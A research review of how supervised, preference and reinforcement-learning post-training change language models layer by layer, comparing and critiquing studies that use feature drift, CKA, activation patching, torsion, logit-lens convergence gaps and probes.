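Reinforcement learning can make small changes in the later layers of a model that already follows instructions. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO and saved 13 checkpoints, including the starting model. At each depth studied, they trained one sparse autoencoder on hidden states from all the checkpoints, so that each feature had the same meaning throughout training. They defined a feature's drift as the change in its average activation from the first checkpoint to the last.

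| Layer (of 28, counting from 0) | 6 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drift of any feature | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

The largest drift is more than four times as big at the last layer as at layer 6. Elsewhere, Du and colleagues report single-feature drifts between 0.11 and 0.81 in size at layer 27, so the table must use a different scale or training run. The autoencoder for layer 27 also left about half of the variation in the hidden states unexplained, and changes in that half would not appear in the drift.

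The features that grew most respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the symbols that surround formulas. To test whether they matter, Du and colleagues added them to the starting model's hidden states at layer 27:

| Share of problems | Starting model | With added features | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the required format | 0.092 | 0.600 | 0.533 |
| Correct and in the required format | 0.050 | 0.192 | 0.175 |
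| Correct in any format | 0.275 | 0.333 | 0.308 |

The added features reproduced the effect of GRPO, which mostly taught the model to present answers in a form the grading program could read. This late change affected the output, but it is no evidence that mathematical information had moved to a later layer. Removing a different set of features, which respond during arithmetic, cut the GRPO model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 0.358 to 0.242, so its calculations depend on more than format. When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy counting answers in any format rose from 0.300 to 0.408.

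### Late changes that depend on the prompt

The base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B differ in late layers only on some texts. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared the two versions by finding, for each text, the ten other texts whose hidden states pointed in the most similar directions in each model, then measuring what fraction of these neighbours the two models shared. With 2,048 texts, chance agreement would be about 0.5%.

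On web pages, matching layers of the base and instruction-tuned versions had similar neighbours at every depth, but on IFEval prompts the later layers agreed much less. Wolfram and Schein suggest that instruction tuning may target functions the late layers perform, or that the developers may have trained only those layers. Neighbours depend on the angles between states, so tuning could also lower the agreement by adding an offset to the states for instruction prompts, without affecting any feature.

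### Evidence for the middle layers

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen divide the network into three stages in their 2024 paper *Layer by Layer*, which is unrelated to Skean and colleagues' later paper of the same name. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on more than 60 language tasks, trained a specialist model on each task alone, and used CKA to compare the multi-task model with each specialist.

In layers 1 to 9, the multi-task model was less similar to the specialists than the base model was on many tasks, so Zhao, Ziser and Cohen call these layers "shared". It became very similar to all the specialists in layers 10 to 15, which they call "transitional". The similarity stayed fairly high in layers 16 to 32, which they call "refinement" layers.

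The transition shows where the multi-task model starts to resemble the specialists, which need not be where tuning changed it most. The specialists all started from the same base model, and their similarity to it generally fell with depth, so training on a single task changed the later layers most. This agrees with the OLMo2 results. The multi-task model's low similarity to the specialists in the first nine layers might also reflect its longer training, which could run for up to 100,000 steps, compared with at most 10,000 for the specialists.

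Patching can show which changes affect the output. *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) copied hidden states from the tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version, one layer at a time, on 80 prompts that each had a better and a worse answer. It measured how much each copied layer raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Of the 16 layers, those in the middle had the largest effect.

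The weak effect in the last layers is puzzling, because patching every token's state after the final layer should nearly reproduce the tuned model's output. A small effect there would mean the tuned model prefers the better answers only slightly more than the base model does. The larger effect in the middle layers would then come from a mixture of the two models that behaves unlike either.

Chaudhury also used LASSO, a regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero, to predict the gain from the distance between the two models' states at each layer. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient (−0.18), so a larger distance there went with a smaller gain. LASSO often keeps only one of several closely related predictors, and neighbouring layers are closely related. This result therefore cannot show that layer 8 is special, especially with only 80 examples and one pair of models.

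Post-training can also change early components. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Some early heads carry an opinion stated in the prompt, and other heads retrieve the correct answer. The ten early heads with the strongest effects in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the heads were chosen for their strength in the tuned model. A line fitted to the early heads' effects in the two models has a slope of 1.33, which suggests a smaller increase of about a third. The answer-retrieval heads hardly changed.

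### Peak layers in MENTIS

Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026), in *MENTIS*, studied the later preference stage by comparing four instruction-tuned models with versions that had gone through preference training. Their measure, torsion, captures how much the token states turn from one layer to the next. Let $C_\ell$ hold the states of a text's $T$ tokens at layer $\ell$, after subtracting their average. Then

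$$M_\ell = \frac{1}{T} C_\ell^\top C_{\ell+1}, \qquad \tau_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{M_\ell - M_\ell^\top}{2}\right\rVert_F$$

If every state only grew or shrank by the same factor between the two layers, $M_\ell$ would be symmetric and the torsion would be 0. Subtracting the average also makes torsion insensitive to a constant offset. For each prompt, Saha and colleagues found the layer where preference training raised torsion the most. All four models have 32 layers.

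| Model pair | Average peak layer | Relative depth | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 29.6 | 0.93 | 0.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 30.1 | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3 | 0.63 | 13.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 14.2 | 0.44 | 3.1 |

The Llama average is misleading because few prompts may peak near layer 20. The standard deviation is 13.4, but it would be 9.2 if the peaks were spread evenly over all 32 layers, so many prompts peak near one end of the network or the other. For example, if two thirds of the prompts peaked at layer 30 and one third at layer 2, the average would be 20.7 and the standard deviation 13.2.

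Saha and colleagues conclude that the depth of the peak depends on the architecture, and describe OLMo-2 and Tülu 3 as close in design. But *The Geometry of Learning* (2026), a study of weight changes, notes that Tülu 3 belongs to the Llama 3 family. If architecture determined the depth of the peak, Tülu 3 should resemble the Llama pair. The difference between them could come from the training recipe or from the instability of the Llama peaks.

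The changes are also tiny, between 0.002 and 0.008 on a torsion of about 0.97 to 0.99. They are larger than the numerical error, which Saha and colleagues put below 0.0001. However, none of these measurements shows whether the peak layer affects the model's behaviour.

### Large changes and useful changes

The layers whose weights change most can differ from those where weight changes are most useful. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters each on ten datasets, producing 1,070 models. Weights changed more in layers closer to the output, but a layer's weight change correlated most strongly with the model's gain in accuracy at a relative depth of about 0.6. At about the same depth, the hidden states of the training texts also began to vary along more directions than in the base model.

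This is a correlation across training runs, so it doesn't prove that the middle layers produced the gains. A dataset that suits a model might both improve its scores and change those layers more. Zhao and colleagues provide a more direct test. They used LoRA and placed roughly the same number of trainable weights in different parts of the network. These are scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

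| Model | Layers trained, by relative depth | Score | Score with all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.28 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| OLMo2-32B | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| OLMo2-1B | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.135 | 0.19 |

The first three rows are the best of several arrangements, which probably exaggerates their advantage. Still, training only the last fifth of the 1B model did clearly worse than training every layer, even though ordinary tuning changes the weights most in the last layers.

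Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, similarly found that the layers containing the most important components for a task were largely unrelated to the layers whose attention patterns and hidden states changed most. They fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering or translation. They identified the important components with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if one connection between components received input from a corrupted prompt. The 400 most important connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of performance. Logit lens scores improved mainly in the later layers.

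### Why the studies disagree

No two of the main comparisons use the same kind of checkpoints, texts and measure:

| Study | Versions compared | Texts | Measure | Where the change or effect is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Base and supervised-tuned | Seven benchmarks | CKA, mean shift | Last eighth of OLMo2-32B |
| Du and colleagues | Tuned, before and after GRPO | Mathematics problems | Feature drift | Last layer |
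| Wolfram and Schein | Base and tuned | Web pages, instructions | Shared neighbours | Late layers, on instructions only |
| Zhao, Ziser and Cohen | Multi-task model and specialists | Language tasks | CKA | Similarity rises in layers 10 to 15 of 32 |
| Chaudhury | Base and tuned | 80 pairs of answers | Patching | Layer 8 of 16 |
| Saha and colleagues | Tuned, before and after preference training | Prompts about values | Torsion | Layers 14 to 30 of 32 |

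The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. CKA and mean shift include the changes from all earlier layers, while torsion compares each layer only with the next. Patching measures an effect on the answer, which can be large at a layer whose states have changed little. The same model could therefore show a late fall in CKA and a strong patching effect at layer 8.

The amount of change also depends on the training method. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that DPO moved hidden states less than supervised training on refusals did. Reinforcement learning can change them even less. *PRISM* (2026) reports CKA for models that had extra pretraining on specialised data and then reinforcement learning. CKA stayed above 0.998 at every layer for the reinforcement-learning stage, while the extra pretraining caused larger dips at depths that varied by model. *The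 Geometry of Learning* measures DPO's weight changes from the supervised checkpoint as well as from the base model, because the difference from the base model may mostly reflect the supervised stage.

Weight changes in late layers do not always mean that reinforcement learning had a special effect on the output. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of the weights changed in several versions of Qwen3-14B, and that reinforcement learning produced a slightly larger maximum change in the output map than one kind of supervised tuning. The paper interprets this as reshaping the output layer, but a small difference in a single maximum is weak evidence for this.

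The measured difference between the same two checkpoints can depend on the prompts, as in Gemma-2-9B. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, training a model to refuse with LoRA moved its hidden states less than full fine-tuning did on harmless requests, but more on jailbreak attempts. The format also matters, because the two versions may split the same text into different tokens. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) warns that these differences can activate different autoencoder features, and aligns the tokens before comparing models.

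The effect of model size is harder to isolate. Li and colleagues measured the average divergence between attention patterns before and after fine-tuning, and found that it was about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. These models also come from different generations, so size may not be the cause. Depth also affects comparisons between models, because the last eighth of the network is eight layers in OLMo2-32B and only two in Llama-3.2-1B. The OLMo2 family is better suited to this question because it has base and supervised-tuned versions at four sizes. Running the same patching test on all four would show whether the middle-layer effect in Llama-3.2-1B also appears in larger models.

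## When a tuned model settles on its answer

Post-training could delay a model's answer without moving any feature that a probe can read. In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) tracked next-token predictions across the layers of six base models and their tuned versions, and found that the tuned versions reached their final prediction later. In one small pair of models, Lu and colleagues found that patching hidden states changed the answers most at a later layer after tuning, although a probe could read the answer at about the same depth as before. Both results are weaker than they first look, because Zhou's delay almost vanishes in one test, on text that a base model wrote, and Lu and colleagues' shift depends on 24 sentences.

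### Distance from the final prediction

Zhou measured how far each layer's lens readout is from the model's own final prediction. If $p_\ell$ is the next-token distribution read from layer $\ell$ and $p_L$ is the distribution after the last layer, the distance is the KL divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\ell \,\|\, p_L) = \sum_t p_\ell(t)\,\ln\frac{p_\ell(t)}{p_L(t)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses the natural logarithm. Zhou calls this distance the convergence gap.

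Suppose that only two next tokens are possible, "Paris" and "Lyon", and that an invented base model and its tuned version both end up giving "Paris" 90%:

| Relative depth | Base: chance of "Paris" | Base: gap | Tuned: chance of "Paris" | Tuned: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.51 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0 | 70% | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 90% | 0 | 90% | 0 |

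At a depth of 0.7, the base model's gap is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.04$. The two models give the same answer, but the tuned one reaches it at a later layer.

The gap also depends on how certain the final prediction is. A layer with a 50% readout has a gap of 0.51 if the tuned model ends at 90%, and 1.61 if it ends at 99%. A model that only became more confident would therefore seem to settle later.

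### Six pairs of models

The models in five of Zhou's six pairs have 4 to 8 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The sixth pair is DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Each model received its usual input format, so only the tuned versions got a chat template. In all six pairs, the tuned version's gap stayed larger than the untuned version's through much of the network.

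To deal with the confidence problem, Zhou matched tokens from the base and tuned versions on three properties of the final prediction: the top token's probability, the entropy, and the top token's lead over the runner-up. At least 80% of the tokens found a match. These are the differences in the late layers:

| Measure | Tuned minus base | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gap with the logit lens, matched tokens | +0.425 nats | 0.356 to 0.493 |
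| Gap with the tuned lens, matched tokens | +0.762 nats | 0.709 to 0.814 |
| Change in the readout from one layer to the next | +0.052 | 0.048 to 0.057 |
| Later changes of the top-ranked token | +0.203 | 0.190 to 0.215 |

In the two-token example, a gap of 0.425 nats corresponds to a layer that assigns "Paris" a probability of 54% when the final output assigns it 90%. The agreement between the two lenses strengthens the evidence, because a change in the format of the hidden states would distort the logit lens's results more than the tuned lens's.

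The last two rows do not use the final prediction. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL that cannot exceed 0.69 nats. The second is how often the model's most likely token still changes in the remaining layers. The tuned models made about one extra change for every five tokens.

### The chat template and the source of the text

The main comparison mixes the effect of the weights with the effects of the template and of the text each model wrote. Zhou separated these for four of the pairs. The tuned model wrote an answer to each prompt, and Zhou then ran exactly the same tokens through the base model without a template, the tuned model with its template, and the tuned model without one. A second run used text that the base model had written. All the figures below come from the logit lens and show the difference from the base model in nats:

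| Who wrote the text | Tokens compared | Tuned with template | Tuned without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | All | +1.181 | +0.549 |
| Tuned model | Matched on final prediction | +0.548 | +0.202 |
| Base model | All | +0.610 | +0.429 |
| Base model | Matched on final prediction | +0.025 | +0.012 |

On the tuned model's own text, removing the template reduces the gap from 1.181 to 0.549, and also matching the final predictions reduces it to 0.202. The last value is the fairest estimate of the effect of the weights alone on such text, and it is about half the headline figure of 0.425.

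On the base model's text, the matched gap is close to zero. Without the template, its interval is −0.040 to 0.064, which excludes the 0.202 found on the tuned model's text. Zhou gives this test less weight because the matching was poorer, leaving an imbalance of up to 0.155 standard deviations, compared with 0.061 in the other run. It isn't clear that such a modest imbalance could hide the whole effect. The delay seems strongest when a tuned model writes its own kind of text in its own format, and it may be absent on other text.

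### Measures that find no delay

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Cai Zhou and Zhang (2025) also used the logit lens and KL divergence, but found almost no difference between base and tuned models in the layer at which the divergence first drops below half of its maximum. The Qwen 2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters give the cleanest comparison, because at smaller sizes the base models were Qwen's mathematics models.

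| Model | Commonsense questions (HellaSwag) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B base (48 layers) | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| 14B tuned | 40 | 41 | 42 |
| 32B base (64 layers) | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| 32B tuned | 60 | 58 | 58 |

The halfway layer never moves by more than one layer. In versions of the same base models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, it comes zero to two layers earlier than in the base. Hu and colleagues describe their lens measures as somewhat unstable, and for one 1.5B model the halfway layer is 20, 1 or 24 depending on the task.

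The two findings can both be right because they come from different measurements. If a tuned model's KL curve were 1.5 times as high as its base's at every layer, Zhou's gap would be larger for the tuned model, but both curves would fall below half their maximum at the same layer. A higher curve means that the last layers change the prediction more, which is not quite the same as changing it later. The extra changes in the top token are better evidence of a real delay, since they do not depend on the height of the curve.

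Multiple-choice questions can also show the layer at which a model settles on its answer. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) uses the logit lens to rank the answer letters at every layer and finds the layer where the model's eventual choice rises the most. In Qwen3-4B, this is layer 25 of 36 on all four datasets tested. On commonsense questions, lens accuracy averages 26% before that layer, about chance for four options, and 87% from that layer on.

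Further LoRA training of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 8,000 to 10,000 questions from each dataset, left the decision layer unchanged in seven of eight cases and moved it earlier in the other (from 23 to 18, in Llama). Both starting models were already instruction-tuned and each test used only 100 questions, so this is a side check and not a comparison of base and tuned models. It does show that training can improve answers without moving the decision layer later, since Qwen's accuracy on one hard dataset rose from 61% to 69% while its layer stayed the same.

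### Exchanging MLPs between the two versions

To find which layers produce the delay, Zhou exchanged MLPs between the base and tuned versions while feeding both the same tokens. Each exchange covered about 40% of the layers, which in Llama 3.1 8B meant layers 0 to 12, 9 to 21 or 19 to 31. A graft puts the tuned model's MLPs into the base model, and a swap does the reverse. Zhou left out DeepSeek-V2-Lite because it sends each token through only some of its MLPs, which changes the meaning of an exchange.

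The table gives the average change in the convergence gap over the last fifth of the layers, in nats, for the other five pairs:

| Exchange | Early window | Middle window | Late window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graft: tuned MLPs into the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Swap: base MLPs into the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

The late effects have the same sign in all five pairs but vary a lot in size. The graft adds between 0.115 (Mistral) and 0.609 (Gemma), and the swap removes between 0.142 (OLMo) and 1.015 (Qwen). Without Gemma and Qwen, the graft would add 0.20 on average and the swap would remove 0.24.

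The content of the late MLPs matters, not just the size of the change they make to the hidden states. To test whether any large disturbance near the output would delay the final prediction, Zhou replaced the graft's effect on the hidden states with random changes of matched size. These moved the gap by only 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real graft on the same prompts.

The comparison between windows is less fair because the layers that Zhou measured, the last fifth, lie inside the late window. A late exchange alters those layers directly, while an early exchange can affect them only through many unaltered layers.

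A larger check in the paper's appendix also weakens the graft result. With 600 prompts and six windows, grafting the late MLPs raised the gap by only 0.070 nats, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.189, so the effect could be zero. Within the grafted window as a whole, however, the gap rose by 0.365 nats.

The swap held up better, at −0.625 nats (−1.076 to −0.201). However, swapping a half-size window just before the late one had an effect of −0.384, about the same as swapping either half of the late window (−0.352 and −0.443). Putting base MLPs into a tuned model makes it settle sooner over a wide range of depths, so the effect is not specific to the last layers. Zhou therefore describes the late MLPs as the most effective place to intervene among those tested, and does not claim that they form a separate module.

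The late MLPs also affect what the model writes, at least in Gemma 3 4B, which Zhou chose because its effects were among the largest. After the late swap, blind judging favoured the unmodified model's assistant style in 94.7% of 225 comparisons, and the average style score fell from 4.73 to 3.93. After an early swap, the score was 4.75. The late swap hardly changed accuracy, with two fewer correct answers out of 60 on MMLU and three more out of 40 on reasoning problems. This fits the idea that late MLPs control the form of an answer more than its content, but results from one model family cannot establish it, and the experiment does not show that the delay itself caused the change in style.

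### Late layers that depend on earlier ones

The weak graft and the strong swap make sense if the tuned late layers work properly only on hidden states from the tuned early layers. A companion paper, *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026), tested this by cutting models at about 60% of their depth and combining the early and late parts in all four ways.

For each prompt, the base and tuned models wrote the same text until they first chose different tokens. At that point Zhou measured the tuned model's choice against the base model's, as the difference between their scores before the softmax (logits). Across five pairs with 4 to 32 billion parameters, replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned ones raised the difference by:

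- 0.759 logits when the early layers came from the base model
- 2.439 logits when the early layers came from the tuned model

The late layers have less than a third of their effect without the early layers that were trained with them. They moved the tuned model's token into first place in 22% of cases when run on the base model's states and in 51% when run on the tuned model's states. In all five pairs, the late layers had more effect with the tuned early layers wherever Zhou placed the cut, from 40% of depth to the final block. Calling the late layers the place where tuning acts would be misleading, even if its effect on the output is largest there.

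Some tuned models have late layers that work without the tuned model's earlier layers. In OpenMath2, a mathematics model built from Llama 3.1 8B, the late layers raised the difference by 3.430 logits on the base model's states and by 3.275 on OpenMath2's own.

Zhou also ran an experiment to see what creates the dependence. Two LoRA runs taught a model to give identical answers in four formats, such as JSON or plain text. The prompt specified the format in ordinary words in one run and with an invented code such as "::DAX::" in the other. The code increased the dependence on tuned early layers by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the dependence rose with all three random seeds in both models. A model must learn to recognise a new code before it can act on it, and the early layers probably help with that. How much of a behaviour ends up in the late layers can therefore depend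 on the wording of the training prompts, even if the answers are the same.

### Who leaves when John promises Mary to leave

Zhou's measurements follow whatever the model is about to write, rather than a particular feature. Lu and colleagues tracked the difference between sentences like "John told Mary to leave", where Mary leaves, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John does. They used 48 sentences, split evenly between the two types and among English, Chinese and German.

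For each sentence, they measured three things:

- **Answers.** The model sees a question such as "Who is understood to leave early?", and its answer is the name to which it gives the higher probability. A second format asks it to choose between two paraphrases, and the score is the average of the two formats.
- **Lens readout.** The result is the accuracy of the logit lens at its best layer.
- **Probe.** A logistic regression reads the hidden states at the names and the verb, in five different combinations. It trains on 47 sentences and tests on the remaining one, 48 times over. The result is the accuracy for the best layer and combination.

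| Model | Answers: base → tuned | Lens: base → tuned | Probe: base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.594 → 0.510 | 0.708 → 0.667 | 0.938 → 0.833 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.573 → 0.510 | 0.688 → 0.583 | 0.812 → 0.625 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.562 → 0.469 | 0.604 → 0.583 | 0.604 → 0.667 |

In every row, the probe does at least as well as the lens, and the lens does better than the answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode more than they use. But part of this ordering arises because the lens and probe figures are each the best of many attempts, while the answers come from a single attempt. Gemma's 0.604 is 29 correct sentences out of 48. A single probe guessing at random would do that well about one time in ten, and this was the best of a large set of probes.

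The lens figures also depend on the prompt. With a prompt that did not mention a task, tuned Llama-3.2-1B reached 0.812 on the lens and 0.719 on its answers, higher than either version in the table, and changing the prompt had a larger effect than tuning did.

Lu and colleagues argue that tuning harms the use of the information more than its encoding, because in Qwen3-0.6B the score for the answers fell by 14.1% of its starting value and the probe's score by 11.2%. In percentage points, the probe's score fell more, by 10.5 compared with 8.4 for the answers. Either way, the gap between the two falls amounts to about one sentence, which is too small to show which was harmed more.

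Tuning had a much clearer effect on which kind of mistake Qwen3-0.6B made. These are its scores on the question format:

| Sentence type | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| "Told" (the nearer name is right) | 0.375 | 0.583 |
| "Promised" (the first name is right) | 0.708 | 0.250 |

Each type has 24 sentences, so the base model chose the first name in 32 of 48 cases, and the tuned model chose the nearer name in 32 of 48. Tuning seems to have replaced a bias toward the first name with a bias toward the nearer one.

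Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *The Curious Case of Control*, found similar habits in older models. The GPT-Neo models, which had no instruction tuning, tended to choose the first name. Two models with further training on question answering did better on "told" sentences than on "promised" ones. Children also misread "promised" sentences this way until about age 10. The first-name habit is surprising because "told" sentences were about 50 times as common as "promised" ones in a sample of web text.

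### Testing the "ten layers later" claim

Lu and colleagues say that in instruction-tuned models the answer becomes usable about ten layers after the probe's best layer, while in base models the two layers coincide. They tested this with activation patching, copying the hidden states at the two names and the verb from one sentence into another of the same type and language, one layer at a time. They counted how often this corrected a wrong answer, then subtracted the rate for patches from "wrong" donor sentences to remove the effect of simply disturbing the model. The results below are for "promised" sentences in the question format.

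| Model | Layers | Probe peak | Patching peak | Relative depth of patching peak | Effect at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 16 | 7 | 9 | 0.56 | +0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 28 | 18 | 18 to 20 | 0.64 to 0.71 | +0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, tuned | 28 | 16 | 26 | 0.93 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 40 | 17 | 27 | 0.68 | +0.19 |

The ten-layer gap is the distance between the probe and patching peaks within one tuned model (layers 16 to 26, or 17 to 27), not how far tuning moved the patching peak. Only Qwen3-0.6B has patching results from both before and after tuning. In that model, tuning moved the patching peak 6 to 8 layers later and the probe peak 2 layers earlier.

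Even the distance of ten layers depends on which probe it is measured from. The probe peak at layer 16 is for all 48 sentences, but the patching effect concerns only the "promised" ones. On those alone, the tuned model's probe peaks at layer 19, so the distance is seven layers. In Qwen3-14B, the probe that reads the second name and the verb peaks at layer 22 for "promised" sentences, so the distance is five layers.

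The 14B results alone also give little support for a late shift. The model's patching peak is at a relative depth of 0.68, within the range of the base Qwen3-0.6B model, and no one ran the patches on its base version. At layer 27, where patching helped most with "promised" sentences, it made "told" sentences worse (−0.42), so it is hard to treat that layer as the place where the model determines who leaves.

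Another limitation is that Lu and colleagues started each patching sweep at the model's probe peak, so they could not have found an earlier patching peak. In base Qwen3-0.6B, the effect was largest at or just after the first layer they tested, and it may have been even larger at earlier layers. If so, the real shift would be greater than 6 to 8 layers. They didn't test the tuned model's earlier layers either.

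Each curve is based on few sentences because only wrong answers can be corrected. On "promised" questions, the tuned model got 18 wrong and the base model 7. The tuned model's curve also jumps, from −0.05 at layer 20 to +0.37 at layer 26, and on "told" sentences from −0.35 at layers 22 to 24 to +0.35 at layer 26. Lu and colleagues suggest that in the middle layers the tuned model has not yet committed to a name, so a foreign state causes confusion. Noise from so few sentences could produce similar jumps.

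A peak at layer 26 of 28 is also surprising because the patch changes the states at the names and the verb, which leaves attention only about two layers to carry the change to the answer. If the effect is real, attention in the last layers must still carry information from the names to the answer. Researchers could test this by blocking attention from the answer to the names in those layers.

### Verbs that give the answer away

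The probe peaks have a further problem, because most of the probes partly memorised verbs. The table compares their accuracy on "promised" sentences, using the second name and the verb, when the training sentences did and did not include the tested verb:

| Model | Layer | Verb seen in training | Verb not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 0.917 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, tuned | 19 | 0.903 | 0.472 |
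| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 7 | 0.917 | 0.250 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, tuned | 2 | 0.625 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 22 | 0.986 | 0.972 |

The scores far below 50% mean the probes had a systematic bias. With a "promised" verb left out, the training set has more "told" sentences, so a probe that does not recognise the verb tends to choose the nearer name.

The test is especially hard in German, where all eight "promised" sentences use *versprach*. Removing that verb forces the probe to generalise from English and Chinese. In base Qwen3-0.6B, the German sentences could account for at most eight of the ten lost, so the probe probably memorises some verbs in the other languages too.

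The probe peaks at layers 16 to 19 in Qwen3-0.6B therefore mainly show where the verb is easiest to link to an answer. They are still evidence that this link did not move towards the output after tuning, but they are weak evidence of where the model represents the grammar. The probe is much cleaner in Qwen3-14B, with accuracy above 0.9 on both tests from layer 12 to layer 25. That plateau ends only two layers before the patching peak at layer 27. A ten-layer gap between where the probe can read the feature and where the model uses it is therefore doubtful in the one model where the probe can be trusted.

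### A later answer without a later feature

Zhou's six pairs and the Qwen3-0.6B pair both suggest that the answer tends to form later in a tuned model. The layer at which a probe reads the relevant feature best need not move, though the evidence for this is narrower. Zhou's result covers six families but no labelled feature, and it weakens when the text and format change. Lu and colleagues' result has a labelled feature, but it rests on one matched pair and a probe that partly memorised verbs.

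The tool-choice results of Wu and colleagues may show the same combination, but their readout and patching results come from different models, and patching had little effect on the base model.

A single experiment could test both parts. Researchers could take Zhou's five pairs without mixture-of-experts layers and a feature with a few thousand labelled sentences, give both models in each pair the same tokens, and run the probe, the lens and the patches at every layer. If the patching peak moved later in most pairs while the probe peak shifted by no more than a layer or two, the evidence for a gap between where a feature can be read and where the model uses it would no longer come from only one 0.6-billion-parameter model.

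## Competing explanations for a late shift

A late peak in a tuned model does not by itself show that a feature moved. At least six explanations could produce one, or something that looks like one:

- Accumulation: information builds up with depth in every model, and tuning has nothing to do with it.
- Relocation: tuning moves the feature to later layers.
- Retention: the base model loses the feature in its last layers, and tuning stops the loss.
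- Later use: the feature stays where it was, and the tuned model turns it into output at a later layer.
- Planned response: the late layers contain the model's decision to comply or refuse, and a probe for harm picks up that decision.
- Input format: the two models received different tokens, or the probe used different token positions.

Several of these explanations could be true of the same model. "Post-training moves the feature later" would normally mean relocation, which so far has little direct support.

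### Accumulation

If information simply builds up across layers, the base and tuned models should have the same rising probe curve and matching lens readouts and patching peaks. Uehara and colleagues' case against this explanation relies on the Qwen3.5-9B pair, where the difference between the two trends could be due to chance.

No one ran the sweep on the base version of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the model with the steepest rise in the study, so their case does not cover it. The base version may also peak late, as some other models without post-training do.

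Accumulation can explain late peaks in tuned models that no one has compared with their base models, but not a difference between a base model and its tuned version. Most of the late peaks in the literature come from tuned models without that comparison.

### Relocation and retention

Relocation and retention can move the peak by the same amount. In this invented example, the base model's probe accuracy peaks halfway through the network, and both tuned models peak at the last layer:

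| Relative depth | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 85% | 92% | 88% | 80% |
| Tuned, if the feature relocates | 75% | 84% | 91% | 93% |
| Tuned, if the model only retains it | 85% | 92% | 92% | 93% |

The two tuned models differ in the first half of the network. Relocation requires a loss there, while retention leaves the early layers alone.

The Qwen3.5-9B sweep has some of each pattern. At layer 30 the tuned model leads the base model by 5.1 points. The base model has by then fallen 2.2 points below its own best score, and the tuned model is 2.9 points above that best score. Retention could account for a little under half of the gap. At layer 32 it could account for 1.4 of 3.0 points. These shares are rough because each score has an error of a point or more.

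The evidence from early layers that post-training moves features later is weaker than it first appears. At layer 4 the tuned model scores 4.6 points below the base model, but its classifiers miss fewer harmful texts (2.3% against 3.6%). The whole deficit comes from safe texts wrongly flagged as harmful (15.7% against 5.2%), which a badly placed decision threshold could explain. At layers 8 and 12 the two models score the same.

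Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, found a clearer case of retention. They gave Llama and Mistral models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and grouped the hidden states at the last token with a clustering algorithm. They then compared the clusters with the answer letters, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. In Llama3-70b, which has 80 layers, the index behaved as follows between layers 40 and 77:

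| Version | Match between clusters and answer letters |
|---|---|
| Original model, question only | Falls from 0.3 to 0.05 |
| Original model, with worked examples in the prompt | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| Model fine-tuned on MMLU questions | About 0.45 |

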